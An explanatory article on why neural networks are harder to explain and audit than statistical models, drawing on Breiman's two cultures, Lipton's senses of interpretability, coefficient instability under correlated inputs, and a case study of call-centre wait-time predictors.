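# From Transparent Statistical Models to Deep-Learning Black Boxes: What Became Hard to Explain and Audit

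## Statistical models, neural networks and the change from one to the other

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as how long a caller will wait, what a house will sell for, or which post a user is likely to open next. For a long time, most were statistical models. A person chose the form of the formula in advance, then fitted its remaining numbers, called parameters, to past data. Many of these formulas fit on one line, and anyone with a calculator can retrace an answer. In the 2010s, neural networks began to replace them. A neural network is also a formula with parameters, but it chains together many simple units in layers, and training determines all its parameters from data. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the researchers who developed the approach, wrote that services such as web search, social-network content filtering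 and shopping recommendations increasingly relied on it. They said a typical system had hundreds of millions of parameters.

Neural networks were often more accurate than the earlier statistical models but much harder to explain, even for the engineers who trained them. This makes it difficult for a customer to get a reason for a decision and for an inspector to check the system against a standard.

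People call a system a black box when its workings are secret or when they are too complex to follow. If a company keeps a three-parameter formula secret, outsiders see only its outputs, but they could understand the formula if the company published it. A neural network can remain too complex to follow even after its owner has published every parameter.

### How a linear model computes

*Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the sale price of a house as its example. The model has two input variables, meaning the measured facts that go into it: floor area in square metres and age in years. The formula is a weighted sum:

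price = b + w₁ × area + w₂ × age

The three parameters are b, w₁ and w₂. Suppose that fitting gives b = 50,000, w₁ = 3,000 and w₂ = −1,000 (the numbers are invented). A house of 100 square metres that is 20 years old then gets an estimate of 50,000 + 300,000 − 20,000 = 330,000. Each parameter is easy to interpret. For every house in the country, an extra square metre adds 3,000 to the estimate if the age stays the same, and an extra year takes off 1,000.

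Fitting finds the parameters that minimize the average squared difference between the model's estimates and the true prices in a record of past sales. Adrien-Marie Legendre published this method, called least squares, in 1805 as a way to compute the orbits of comets, and Carl Friedrich Gauss connected it to probability theory four years later. For a linear model, algebra gives the best parameters exactly, provided that no input variable merely repeats the others.

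Before any fitting starts, a person has already chosen to use area and age as the inputs, to add their effects together, and to measure error by its square. The choice of error measure alone can matter a lot. The textbook chapter takes twenty points on a line of slope 2 and replaces one value with 10,000, as a typing error might. Least squares then gives a slope of 22.88, while minimising the average absolute error gives 2.00.

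### How a neural network computes

A single unit of a modern network computes

max(0, b + w·x)

Here x is the list of inputs and w is a list of weights, one per input. The expression w·x is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. So the unit computes the same kind of weighted sum as the house formula, then replaces any negative result with zero. The textbook chapter describes linear regression as a single artificial neuron without the cut-off at zero.

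A network with many layers depends on the cut-off between them. Without it, the output of one weighted sum would go straight into another, the two would collapse algebraically into one weighted sum, and a hundred layers could do no more than one. *Neural Networks*, a set of course notes, explains that the cut-off prevents this merging, so the model can treat different regions of the inputs differently.

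A tiny network for the house example, again with invented numbers, shows the effect. It has two units, h₁ and h₂, and an output that combines them:

h₁ = max(0, −60 + 1 × area − 0.5 × age)

h₂ = max(0, −50 − 0.2 × area + 1 × age)

price = 150,000 + 4,000 × h₁ + 1,000 × h₂

For the house of 100 square metres and 20 years, h₁ is 30 and h₂ is 0, because its sum came out at −50. The estimate is 270,000, and one more year of age would lower it by 2,000. For a cottage of 50 square metres that is 90 years old, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 30. The estimate is 180,000, and one more year would *raise* it by 1,000. In this network, age lowers the estimate for an ordinary house and raises it for a very old one, which the linear formula could not express. But the network no longer contains a single number that gives the effect of age. A patient reader can still work out how nine parameters produce an estimate, but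 real networks have layer after layer, each feeding its outputs into the next, and each layer may hold thousands of units.

No formula gives the best parameters for such a network, so engineers search for them step by step, starting from random values. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers, and calculates for each parameter how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and takes the next batch. Backpropagation calculates these rates of change with the chain rule from calculus, starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the layers.

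The same method can fit the linear model, where a single step is easy to follow. For one example, each weight changes by

−η × (estimate − true value) × input

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the model estimates 330,000 for a house that sold for 310,000, the error is positive and both weights go down. The weight on area moves five times as far as the weight on age, because the inputs are 100 and 20. Training repeats this until the average error stops falling. The engineers then measure the error on a test set, a group of examples that they kept out of training, since a model with many parameters can fit the quirks of its own training data and fail on anything new.

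With a linear model, a person chooses the meaningful quantities and how to combine them, then estimates a few numbers from the data. With a network, the person chooses the training examples, the number and type of layers, the measure of error and the learning rate. Training determines what the units respond to, which LeCun and colleagues regard as the key aspect of the method. Earlier image-recognition systems needed engineers to design a "feature extractor", a procedure that turned raw pixels into useful quantities. In a trained network, the first layer typically detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and later layers respond to parts of familiar objects, though no engineer specified any of these.

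People still make design and training decisions when they build a neural network. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they chose eight layers, enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, and cut the learning rate by hand whenever progress stalled. But a reader can't learn from these choices what a given unit in the network does.

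### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) describes two ways of working in his profession. He pictures nature as a box, with input variables going in on one side and responses coming out on the other. Members of the data-modelling culture assume a form for what happens inside the box, typically a formula with random noise, and fit its parameters. They test how well the formula fits the data and draw conclusions about nature from the parameters. Members of the algorithmic culture, then a minority of statisticians, treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for any function that predicts the responses well and judge it by its accuracy on new data.

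Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data-modelling culture and 2% in the algorithmic one, but cited no survey. In *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, Eloyan (2021) surmised that the algorithmic group had grown beyond 2%, and conceded that this was also a guess without data. Breiman's figures are best read as the impression of an insider who was arguing that attachment to data models had led his colleagues to questionable conclusions.

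Breiman formed that opinion during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project of the 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments its molecules break into, to tell whether it contained chlorine. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure, and used 25,000 to build a model and 5,000 to test it. Two standard statistical methods performed poorly because the spectra varied in length. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes–no questions, was 95% accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. When he described the method to a friend, a prominent statistician at Berkeley, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?" Breiman had none, and didn't need one to predict whether a compound contained chlorine.

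The line between the cultures is less sharp than the percentages suggest. Breiman counted among his algorithmic projects an attempt to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables using linear regression, the standard example of a data model. (The attempt failed because the final model gave too many false alarms.) The work was algorithmic because he judged the formula by its predictions for two years of data that he had set aside. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) goes further and calls the distinction arbitrary, since even the general statement that a response equals some function of the inputs plus noise is a data model. That seems right about the formulas, but analysts still differ in what they require of a formula before trusting it. This is the difference that matters for explanation, because an analyst who requires only accuracy on new cases does not need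 a formula that a person can read.

Statisticians looking back twenty years later disagreed about how their field had developed. *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* (2020) describes a division that kept growing, especially after the arrival of deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. *Comments on "Two Cultures"* (He and Wang, 2021) is more positive and credits Breiman with preparing statisticians for the era of data science.

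### How practice changed

Breiman's examples show that some models were hard to interpret before deep learning. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. He once used an overhead projector to explain a large tree about delays in criminal trials to a room of Colorado judges. But by the 1990s researchers were combining trees into ensembles. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and combines their votes. Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability. In 1997 Yali Amit and Donald Geman described a system for reading handwritten digits that averaged more than 1,000 trees and had an error rate of 0.7%. When Breiman called accurate prediction methods black boxes, he included forests and support vector machines (another technique of the 1990s) as well as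 neural networks. He meant that they were complex, not that anyone was hiding them. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that they didn't have to be complex.

Alan Turing had already remarked in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" (quoted in Bau, 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*).

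Neural networks took a long time to become the main example of the problem. Backpropagation became widely understood in the mid-1980s and raised high hopes, but networks with many layers proved disappointing. LeCun and colleagues recall that most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s because they believed training would get stuck at poor solutions. Krizhevsky and his co-authors later gave a different explanation, that the networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had at the time.

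Faster processors and larger datasets both arrived in the 2000s. Graphics processors, whose development the video-game industry had funded, let researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster. Speech recognition benefited first. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton date the renewed interest to 2009, when two graduate students slightly beat the best existing system on a standard speech test. By 2012 Google was using a network for voice search on Android phones. Image recognition needed more labelled data. Most earlier collections held tens of thousands of labelled pictures, while ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators assembled, held more than 15 million.

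Models in the 2012 ImageNet contest had to identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the model's five best guesses. Krizhevsky and his co-authors won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Both entries averaged several models. The winning entry used seven networks, two of which had trained on additional ImageNet pictures, but one network alone still had a lower error rate than the runner-up, at 18.2%. The basic network had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on 1.2 million pictures with two graphics processors.

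The contest's inputs were the pixel values of photographs, and a single pixel value means nothing on its own. Breiman had already named image and speech recognition as problems for which data models were plainly unsuitable. The contest therefore provides little evidence about how a network would compare with a fitted formula on a short table of meaningful facts, such as the length of a queue and the number of staff on duty.

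Among researchers in computer vision, though, it settled the argument. Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that not long before, the field's leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Within a year or two of the contest, the field had switched to networks anyway. In June 2012, Simon Prince had published a textbook that aimed to unify computer vision around models built from explicit probabilities. Prince, whose next book was about deep learning, said in an interview, RBC Borealis' *understanding deep learning*, that the field went in a completely different direction because of the contest paper, which appeared later that year.

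## What makes a model transparent

Breiman graded models for interpretability but gave no test for it, and many researchers after him used the word just as loosely. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that it covered several different ideas. A transparent model is, roughly, one whose path from inputs to output a person can follow and check directly. Lipton split this into three properties, and a model can have one of them without the others. (He treated post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact, as another subject.)

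### Lipton's three senses

A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. The house-price formula easily meets this definition. How much time is reasonable is a matter of judgement, and researchers have no standard test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey in which people answered multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output.

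Even a linear model with eight inputs can be hard to follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked laypeople to guess a linear model's predictions of New York apartment prices. The model had two inputs for some participants and eight for others. About half of each group could see the coefficients, which are the weights on the inputs. Participants who saw two coefficients guessed best, and those who saw eight did worst, behind those who saw none.

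A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can understand. In a medical decision tree, for example, one question might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.

Algorithmic transparency, Lipton's third sense, concerns the training procedure. Linear models have it because algebra is guaranteed to find their best parameters. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning had no comparable guarantee of working on a new problem. Some later authors use the term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny. Any neural network would meet that definition once its owner published the parameters, even if its training came with no guarantee.

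### Predictability and disclosure

A model is predictable if a person can foresee the effect of a small change in its inputs. A linear model with thousands of inputs is predictable even though nobody could run it by hand, because one more unit of any input always changes the output by that input's weight. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) lists a similar property, the robustness of predictions to small changes, separately from simulatability.

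A simulatable rule can also be unpredictable. One such rule is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat both steps on each new result, forty times in all. Anyone with a calculator can do this, but a change in the tenth decimal place of the starting number can change the answer completely.

Disclosure means people outside the organisation can see the formula and its parameters. It depends on what the owner does, while the three senses of transparency depend on the model and how its builders fitted it. For example, the two-input apartment formula was equally simple whether or not participants could see its coefficients.

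Disclosure can also make a model less accurate. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, partly because people could interpret it. A borrower who knows that the score depends on the ratio of debt to available credit can improve the score by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before, without becoming any more able to repay.

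### Four hard cases

| Model | Can a person run it? | Does each part have a meaning? | Is the training understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with 10,000 inputs | Usually not | Only if every input has one | Yes |
| Decision tree hundreds of levels deep | One case, slowly; the whole tree, no | Each question does on its own | The steps are, but not which tree they will produce |
| Short rule using engineered inputs | Yes | No | Depends on how someone found the rule |
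| Simple published formula that is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes, if least squares fitted it |

A linear model with 10,000 inputs can be easier to use than it sounds. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at Fair Isaac (the company behind FICO scores), described one in a comment on Breiman's paper. From twelve months of bills and payments, the company derived about 100 characteristics, such as how often a customer had been more than two months behind in the past six months. It divided each characteristic into about ten intervals and fitted separate weights for about ten groups of customers, giving about 10,000 weights. But each customer belongs to one group and falls into one interval per characteristic, so a clerk could calculate a score with about 100 look-ups and a sum. Each weight also has a plain meaning. Hoadley mentions that lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve the model before the company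 could use it.

A genetic model that spreads its evidence over a million inputs is much less transparent. *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an earlier version of Lipton's argument published on KDnuggets, questions whether listing such a model's few largest weights could describe it faithfully.

Lipton distinguishes the size of a decision tree from the work needed to make one prediction with it. A full tree of 20 levels has about a million end points, but each case passes through only 20 questions. A tree with hundreds of levels can't be full, because no training set is large enough to fill it, so only some of its branches are that long. Each question on a long branch is readable, but the 250th applies only to cases that gave a particular series of answers to the previous 249, and no one can keep all those answers in mind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* capped the depth of its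 trees for this reason. Training is also only partly transparent. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error.

A short rule might be "refuse the loan if component 3 is above 1.2", where component 3 is a combination of 200 columns that a computer produced while compressing the data. The rule is easy to apply, but nobody could say what it means. It is a counterexample to the claim in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. It also weakens the usual contrast between linear models and neural networks. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of networks, while networks tend to work from raw inputs that people understand.

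The wrong formula passes on every count because none of the three senses mentions accuracy. Breiman's criticism of data models starts from this gap.

### Breiman's objection to readable coefficients

Breiman's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fitted coefficient describes the mechanism of the model.
2. It describes nature only to the extent that the model imitates nature well.
3. The checks that statisticians normally use can pass a model that imitates nature badly.
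4. An analyst can therefore have a clear coefficient and a satisfactory check, and still draw a false conclusion.

Breiman himself says the first two premises are close to truisms, so most of the argument depends on the third. He supported it with a simulation in which seven inputs had a curved relationship to the outcome. Standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. He also recalled a 1993 seminar at which William Cleveland, a pioneer of checking models by plotting their errors, admitted that these plots could not reveal a poor fit with more than four or five inputs.

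Breiman's main example is a study of faculty pay. A well-known university statistician collected the personnel files of the whole faculty and fitted a linear regression of salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance, such as the number of papers and the teaching record. The coefficient on gender was significant at the 5% level, meaning that a value so far from zero would occur less than one time in twenty if gender made no difference *and the linear model were true*. People took this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman asked whether the data could answer the question, whether a significance test made sense when the sample was the entire population, and whether anyone should have used a data model.

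He didn't show that the conclusion was false or say how the model might have gone wrong, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose that pay depends only on the number of papers, and each paper raises it by more than the one before. A straight line fitted to this data will overestimate pay in the middle of the range. If most of the women are in the middle, the regression will give gender a negative coefficient, even though the university pays women and men with the same record equally. The same error could hide real discrimination if most of the women are at the two ends.

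Breiman's hepatitis example used data on 155 patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 inputs. Logistic regression was wrong for 17.4% of held-out test patients, while predicting that everyone would survive is wrong for 20.6%. Inputs 7 and 11 appeared most important from the coefficients, but when Breiman refitted the model with only those two, its error rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. A random forest had an error of 12.3% and ranked inputs 12 and 17 highest instead, and a logistic regression on input 12 alone had an error of 15.7%. With so few patients, a gap of two percentage points is only three or four people, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But anyone who had treated the first regression's coefficients as medical knowledge would have been badly misled.

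The objection has limits. In his reply to commentators, Breiman accepted data models where scientists already know the mechanism well enough to write down the formula. The objection is also weaker when nobody reads a coefficient as a cause. Cynthia Rudin, in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of predicting reoffending from past crimes. Past crimes don't cause future ones, but a judge can still see how a readable model reached its estimate.

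### How correlated inputs exchange coefficients

Breiman's remedy was to judge models by their predictions on new data. That catches a poor fit, but a model can predict well and still have misleading coefficients if two of its inputs carry nearly the same information.

Suppose that a house-price model has two measurements of floor area, one by the seller (s) and one by a surveyor (v), and that they never differ by more than a square metre. Here are two possible models, with invented numbers:

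Model A: price = 50,000 + 4,000 × s − 1,000 × v

Model B: price = 50,000 − 1,000 × s + 4,000 × v

| Seller's figure (m²) | Surveyor's figure (m²) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 290,000 | 290,000 |
| 100 | 101 | 349,000 | 354,000 |
| 121 | 120 | 414,000 | 409,000 |

The estimates differ by less than 1.5%, but the two coefficients are swapped. An extra square metre on the surveyor's figure lowers the estimated price by 1,000 in model A and raises it by 4,000 in model B. Least squares would have produced model A if the three houses had sold for exactly the prices in model A's column, and model B if two of those prices had been changed by 5,000. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients fairly precisely, at 3,000 per square metre, but provide very little information about how to divide it between them.

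The two models give the same result only when the measurements agree. If a seller reports 100 square metres and the surveyor finds 120, model A gives 330,000 and model B gives 430,000.

Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor:

1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one input that the other inputs account for. The factor is the number of times this overlap multiplies the variance of that input's coefficient. It is 10 when R² is 0.9, 100 when R² is 0.99, and about 540 for the three houses.

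Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, found the same effect in real data. They used 81 features of a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature below which it becomes a superconductor. Two of these features, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses, are nearly identical, and each correlates with that temperature in the same direction, but the fitted model gave them weights of opposite sign. The model still accounted for about 74% of the variation in both the training data and unseen materials. A larger sample made the weights more stable but left their signs opposed. Penalizing large weights removed most of the conflict, but the pattern of weights then depended on the penalty strength the researchers chose, even where accuracy hardly changed.

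Adding or removing an input can have a similar effect. Lipton notes that the link between vaccination and the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. To interpret a coefficient, a reader therefore needs to know which other inputs were in the model.

### Whether a reader can catch a wrong model

Defenders of readable models can accept all of this and reply that someone who knows the subject can at least find the models' mistakes. In a comment on Breiman's paper, Bradley Efron made the related point that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones.

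In the best-known case, described by Caruana (2017) in *Transparent ML*, a set of readable rules for predicting which pneumonia patients would die linked asthma to a *lower* risk. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. The rule was accurate about past patients, but a hospital using it to decide whom to admit could have denied asthmatics the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rule. Caruana thought that a neural network trained on the same data had probably learned the same pattern, and asked what other bad patterns it might contain.

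Rudin describes a New York project in which her team predicted manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' notes and electrical records going back to the 1880s. More complex methods were no more accurate than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could understand the regression, so their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem.

A reader also has to know what the model is for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that a pneumonia model with the asthma pattern is correct for an insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under existing care. The model needs repair only if a hospital will use it to choose treatments.

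Showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting its mistakes, because they may have too much to look at. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected the estimate less than those who couldn't. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers flagged the apartment as unusual, which suggests that the numbers had distracted people from the odd floor plan. The participants were laypeople recruited online, and an estate agent might have done better. Transparency also doesn't always do harm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicting demand for bicycles made slightly smaller errors with a readable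 model than with a black box, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Expertise doesn't help people catch a mistake that agrees with what they already believe. One question in Breiman's decision tree for trial delays separated District N, where cases took longer, from the other districts. Breiman heard one Colorado judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The tree showed only that the delays were longer, which harder cases or a shortage of judges could also explain. *Transparent AI* (2025) cites research in which laypeople trusted explanations that matched the model, while experts trusted explanations that matched their prior knowledge.

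Errors that look sensible are the hardest to catch. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), readable models selected a company's number of personnel as an important input because it was strongly correlated with the outcome, but the correlation came from the size of the company. A manager could easily conclude that hiring more people would improve the outcome, and nothing in the formula would look wrong. The researchers then restricted the inputs using a diagram of which factors cause which, and one of their methods recovered nearly all the terms of the process that had generated the data, though with different coefficients.

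## Call-centre wait estimates: from a queue formula to a neural network

When a call centre can't answer a call at once, it can tell the caller how long the wait is likely to be. The caller can then stay on the line, hang up or ask for a call back. For the simplest kind of queue, a one-line formula gives the best possible estimate from the number of callers ahead, the number of agents and the average length of a call. Many call centres have more complicated queues, and researchers have tried other predictors for them, including neural networks.

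### The queue-length formula

Suppose that all the agents are busy and that they take callers in order of arrival. If there are 20 agents and a call lasts 350 seconds on average, one of the agents finishes a call every 350/20 = 17.5 seconds on average. A new caller with 7 people ahead has to wait for 8 calls to finish: 7 to clear the queue and one more to free an agent. So the expected wait is

(callers ahead + 1) × mean service time / number of agents = 8 × 350 / 20 = 140 seconds

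Thiongane, Chan and L'Ecuyer (2016), in *New history-based delay predictors for service systems*, give the conditions under which this formula is exact: the agents must be interchangeable, nobody may hang up, and call lengths must follow an exponential distribution. With that distribution, an agent who has been talking for ten minutes is no more likely to finish in the next minute than one who has just picked up. With any other distribution, an exact estimate would also depend on how long each of the 20 current calls had already lasted.

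The 140 seconds is only an average. Under the same conditions, the wait is the sum of 8 independent gaps, each with a standard deviation of 17.5 seconds, so the wait's standard deviation is 17.5 × √8, or about 49 seconds. Even an exact formula will often be wrong by most of a minute.

The formula can also allow for people who hang up. Suppose that callers lose patience after 10 minutes on average (an invented figure), again with an exponential distribution. The queue now moves whenever an agent finishes a call or someone ahead gives up. With c callers still ahead, the mean time to the next move is

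1 / (20/350 + c/600) seconds

The sum of these times from c = 7 down to c = 0 is about 128 seconds. This version is harder to do in one's head, but every term still has a meaning.

Engineers can check such formulas by reading them. In *Expected Wait Time in ICM Script* (2011), a discussion on a Cisco forum, Bill Webb went through the steps of a wait formula to confirm that its multiplication sign was correct. Multiplying the number of waiting calls by the average handling time gives the total work in the queue, and dividing that by the number of agents gives the wait. A reader can also see that Webb's version has no "+ 1". If the count leaves out the new caller, his formula gives 123 seconds in the example above instead of 140.

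### The last caller's wait

A simpler rule is to tell each new caller how long the last person to reach an agent had waited, which doesn't require knowing the number of agents or the length of a call. In *Real-Time Delay Estimation Based on Delay History* (2009), Ibrahim and Whitt compared this rule with the queue-length formula, which was the standard method at the time. They found that in a very large or very busy queue with steady demand, the simpler rule's errors become negligible relative to the average wait.

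The rule is biased when demand changes, because its information is out of date. Its estimate is too low while the queue is growing and too high while it is shrinking. A caller who reaches an agent after 112 seconds joined the queue 112 seconds ago. The 20 agents in the example finish 20 calls every 350 seconds on average. If 25 people phone every 350 seconds, 8 will have joined the queue since that caller did. The last of the 8 has 7 people ahead and should expect to wait 140 seconds, but the rule's estimate is 112. If only 15 people phone every 350 seconds, it takes 187 seconds for 8 to join, so the estimate is 187 seconds for a caller who should again expect to wait 140.

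Ibrahim and Whitt later showed that rules of this type can have a large bias, especially when a system alternates between overload and spare capacity, according to *Real-Time Prediction of Delay Distribution in Service Systems using Mixture Density Networks* (Raeis, Tizghadam and Leon-Garcia, 2019).

Researchers have proposed several readable corrections. One multiplies the last caller's wait by (callers ahead now + 1) / (callers ahead of the last caller + 1), which should remove the lag. Thiongane, Chan and L'Ecuyer suggested averaging the waits of earlier callers who joined a queue of the same length. In a simulated single queue, this average came very close to the exact formula.

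### Agents with different skills

In many call centres, some agents can take only certain types of call, so the formula has no correct number of agents to divide by. The same three researchers simulated an example in *Waiting time predictors for multi-skill call centers* (2015). One group of agents takes only type 1 calls, and the other takes both types but always serves waiting type 2 callers first. In the fourth hour of the simulated day, the first group has 8 agents and the second has 10, and a type 1 call lasts 20 minutes on average.

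For a type 1 caller with 3 people ahead, the formula gives 4 × 20 / 8 = 10 minutes if only the first group of agents counts, and 4 × 20 / 18, or about 4½ minutes, if all agents do. Neither is right, because the second group helps with type 1 calls only when no type 2 caller is waiting. Over the whole day, it answered 20% of the type 1 calls that agents took. Unlike in a single queue, the wait also depends on people who haven't phoned yet, because a type 2 caller who arrives later can go first.

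The researchers therefore fitted two models to simulated calls. Both used three inputs: the last caller's wait, the length of the caller's own queue, and the length of the other queue. The first was an additive model, which sums one separate curve for each input:

wait = f₁(last wait) + f₂(own queue) + f₃(other queue)

Each curve was a spline, a smooth line made of short polynomial pieces. A manager can plot the three curves and read an estimate off them. The second model combined three numbers using a neural network with three hidden layers of 180 units each, or about 66,000 parameters.

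Both models had about half the mean squared error of the last-caller rule, and the splines did slightly better than the network. For type 1 calls in a version with short queues, the mean squared errors were 95,071 for the last-caller rule, 47,011 for the network and 45,609 for the splines. The researchers also tried both models on a single queue, where the exact formula was available, and both came within 1% of the formula's error. The formula had a typical error of 344 seconds there, on an average wait of 1,760 seconds, and no model could have removed that error because it came from chance.

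### A comparison on real calls

Simulated callers behave as their programmers decide, so a test on real calls is more informative. Thiongane, Chan and L'Ecuyer (2020), in *Delay Predictors in Multi-skill Call Centers*, used a Rotterdam call centre's records for all of 2014. The centre had 312 agents and received 1,543,164 calls of 27 types. Agents answered 56% of the calls immediately and 38% after a wait, and callers hung up in the other 6%. The researchers studied the five most common call types (T1 to T5), which made up more than 80% of the total. They left out Mondays, when the pattern of calls was different, and counted only callers who had waited and then reached an agent.

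The log recorded when each call arrived and ended, but not the state of the queues at that moment. The researchers wrote a simulator to replay the year and recover this information. They then ranked the possible inputs with a method based on random forests, which measures how much accuracy falls when an input's values are shuffled. They kept ten: the time of day, the lengths of the five queues, the total number of agents, the number serving the caller's type, the last caller's wait, and the average wait of earlier callers who had found the same queue length. Dropping the rest made a difference of less than 0.1%.

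The researchers fitted each model to 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. Their error measure was

error = 100 × √(average of (actual wait − estimate)²) / average actual wait

A score of 40 means the typical error is 40% of the average wait, with large errors counting for more than small ones. The researchers tried splines, a deep network and lasso regression, a linear model with a penalty on the total size of its weights.

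| Predictor | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last caller's wait | 44.3 | 57.7 | 51.8 | 44.5 | 66.1 |
| Last caller's wait, scaled by queue length | 71.2 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 68.5 | 80.3 |
| Average wait at the same queue length | 44.3 | 56.5 | 51.6 | 42.4 | 62.4 |
| Lasso regression | 41.5 | 51.5 | 47.1 | 38.5 | 51.7 |
| Additive splines | 39.6 | 49.2 | 45.5 | 39.5 | 50.1 |
| Deep network | 36.1 | 46.2 | 44.8 | 37.7 | 48.7 |
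| Deep network without two of its inputs | 39.7 | 49.2 | 46.9 | 38.5 | 50.3 |

The network was the most accurate predictor for every call type. The correction that scales the last caller's wait by queue length was the least accurate, although it seems sensible in theory.

T1's average wait was 77 seconds, so its scores correspond to typical errors of about 34.1 seconds for the last-caller rule, 32.0 for lasso regression, 30.5 for the splines and 27.8 for the network. The network's advantage over the readable splines was about 3 seconds. These figures are approximate because the 77-second average comes from a summary of the whole year, including Mondays, and the paper doesn't specify whether it includes callers who got through at once. If it does, the average for callers who waited was nearer 200 seconds, and the network's advantage was about 7 seconds.

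For T1, the splines achieved 57% of the network's improvement over the last-caller rule. For the other four types, the better of the two readable models achieved between 74% and 92%.

The choice of inputs mattered about as much as the choice of model. When the researchers removed the time of day and the average wait at the same queue length, the network's error for T1 rose from 36.1 to 39.7, which cancelled its advantage over the splines with all ten inputs. For the other types too, the network without those two inputs was never more accurate than the more accurate readable model with them. Removing the two inputs also raised the splines' error for T1, to 41.9, so the network was still more accurate when both models had the same inputs. But a call centre with little engineering time might gain as much from recording one more useful fact as from replacing a readable model.

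The comparison may also have put the splines at an unnecessary disadvantage. An additive model can only add up the separate effects of its inputs, but the queue-length formula divides the number of callers by the number of agents. Ten more callers matter much less with 100 agents on duty than with 10, and no sum of separate curves can express that. A network can learn it from the data. The researchers could have given the splines the ratio of callers to agents as an extra input, but they didn't test this. In 2016 Ang and colleagues had used a similar idea for emergency departments, combining lasso regression with quantities from queueing theory.

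The study also covers only one call centre in one year and gives no margins of error. The researchers left out everyone who hung up. Long waits make more callers hang up, so the waits in the data are probably somewhat shorter than the waits that callers faced. The readable models were also harder to interpret than they might look, because two of the ten inputs were themselves estimates of the wait. The separate weights on those two inputs may mean as little as those on the two measurements of floor area in the house-price example.

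### Whole distributions and general queues

A single number doesn't show a caller how uncertain the estimate is. Raeis and colleagues trained a network to predict the full distribution of the next caller's wait as a mixture of bell curves. A centre could then announce a time that only one caller in ten would exceed. In their simulations, the same last wait could be followed by a much longer or much shorter one, depending on whether the queue was growing or shrinking, so a single number can mislead. The waits of the last 50 callers partly indicated which was happening. A simpler network that used these waits to predict only the average had a mean squared error about 73% lower than the last-caller rule when demand rose and fell over the day.

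Thiongane, Chan and L'Ecuyer did the same kind of work with real call-centre data in *Learning-based prediction of conditional wait time distributions in multiskill call centers* (2020). They used splines and random forests as well as neural networks, so predicting a whole distribution of wait times doesn't require a neural network.

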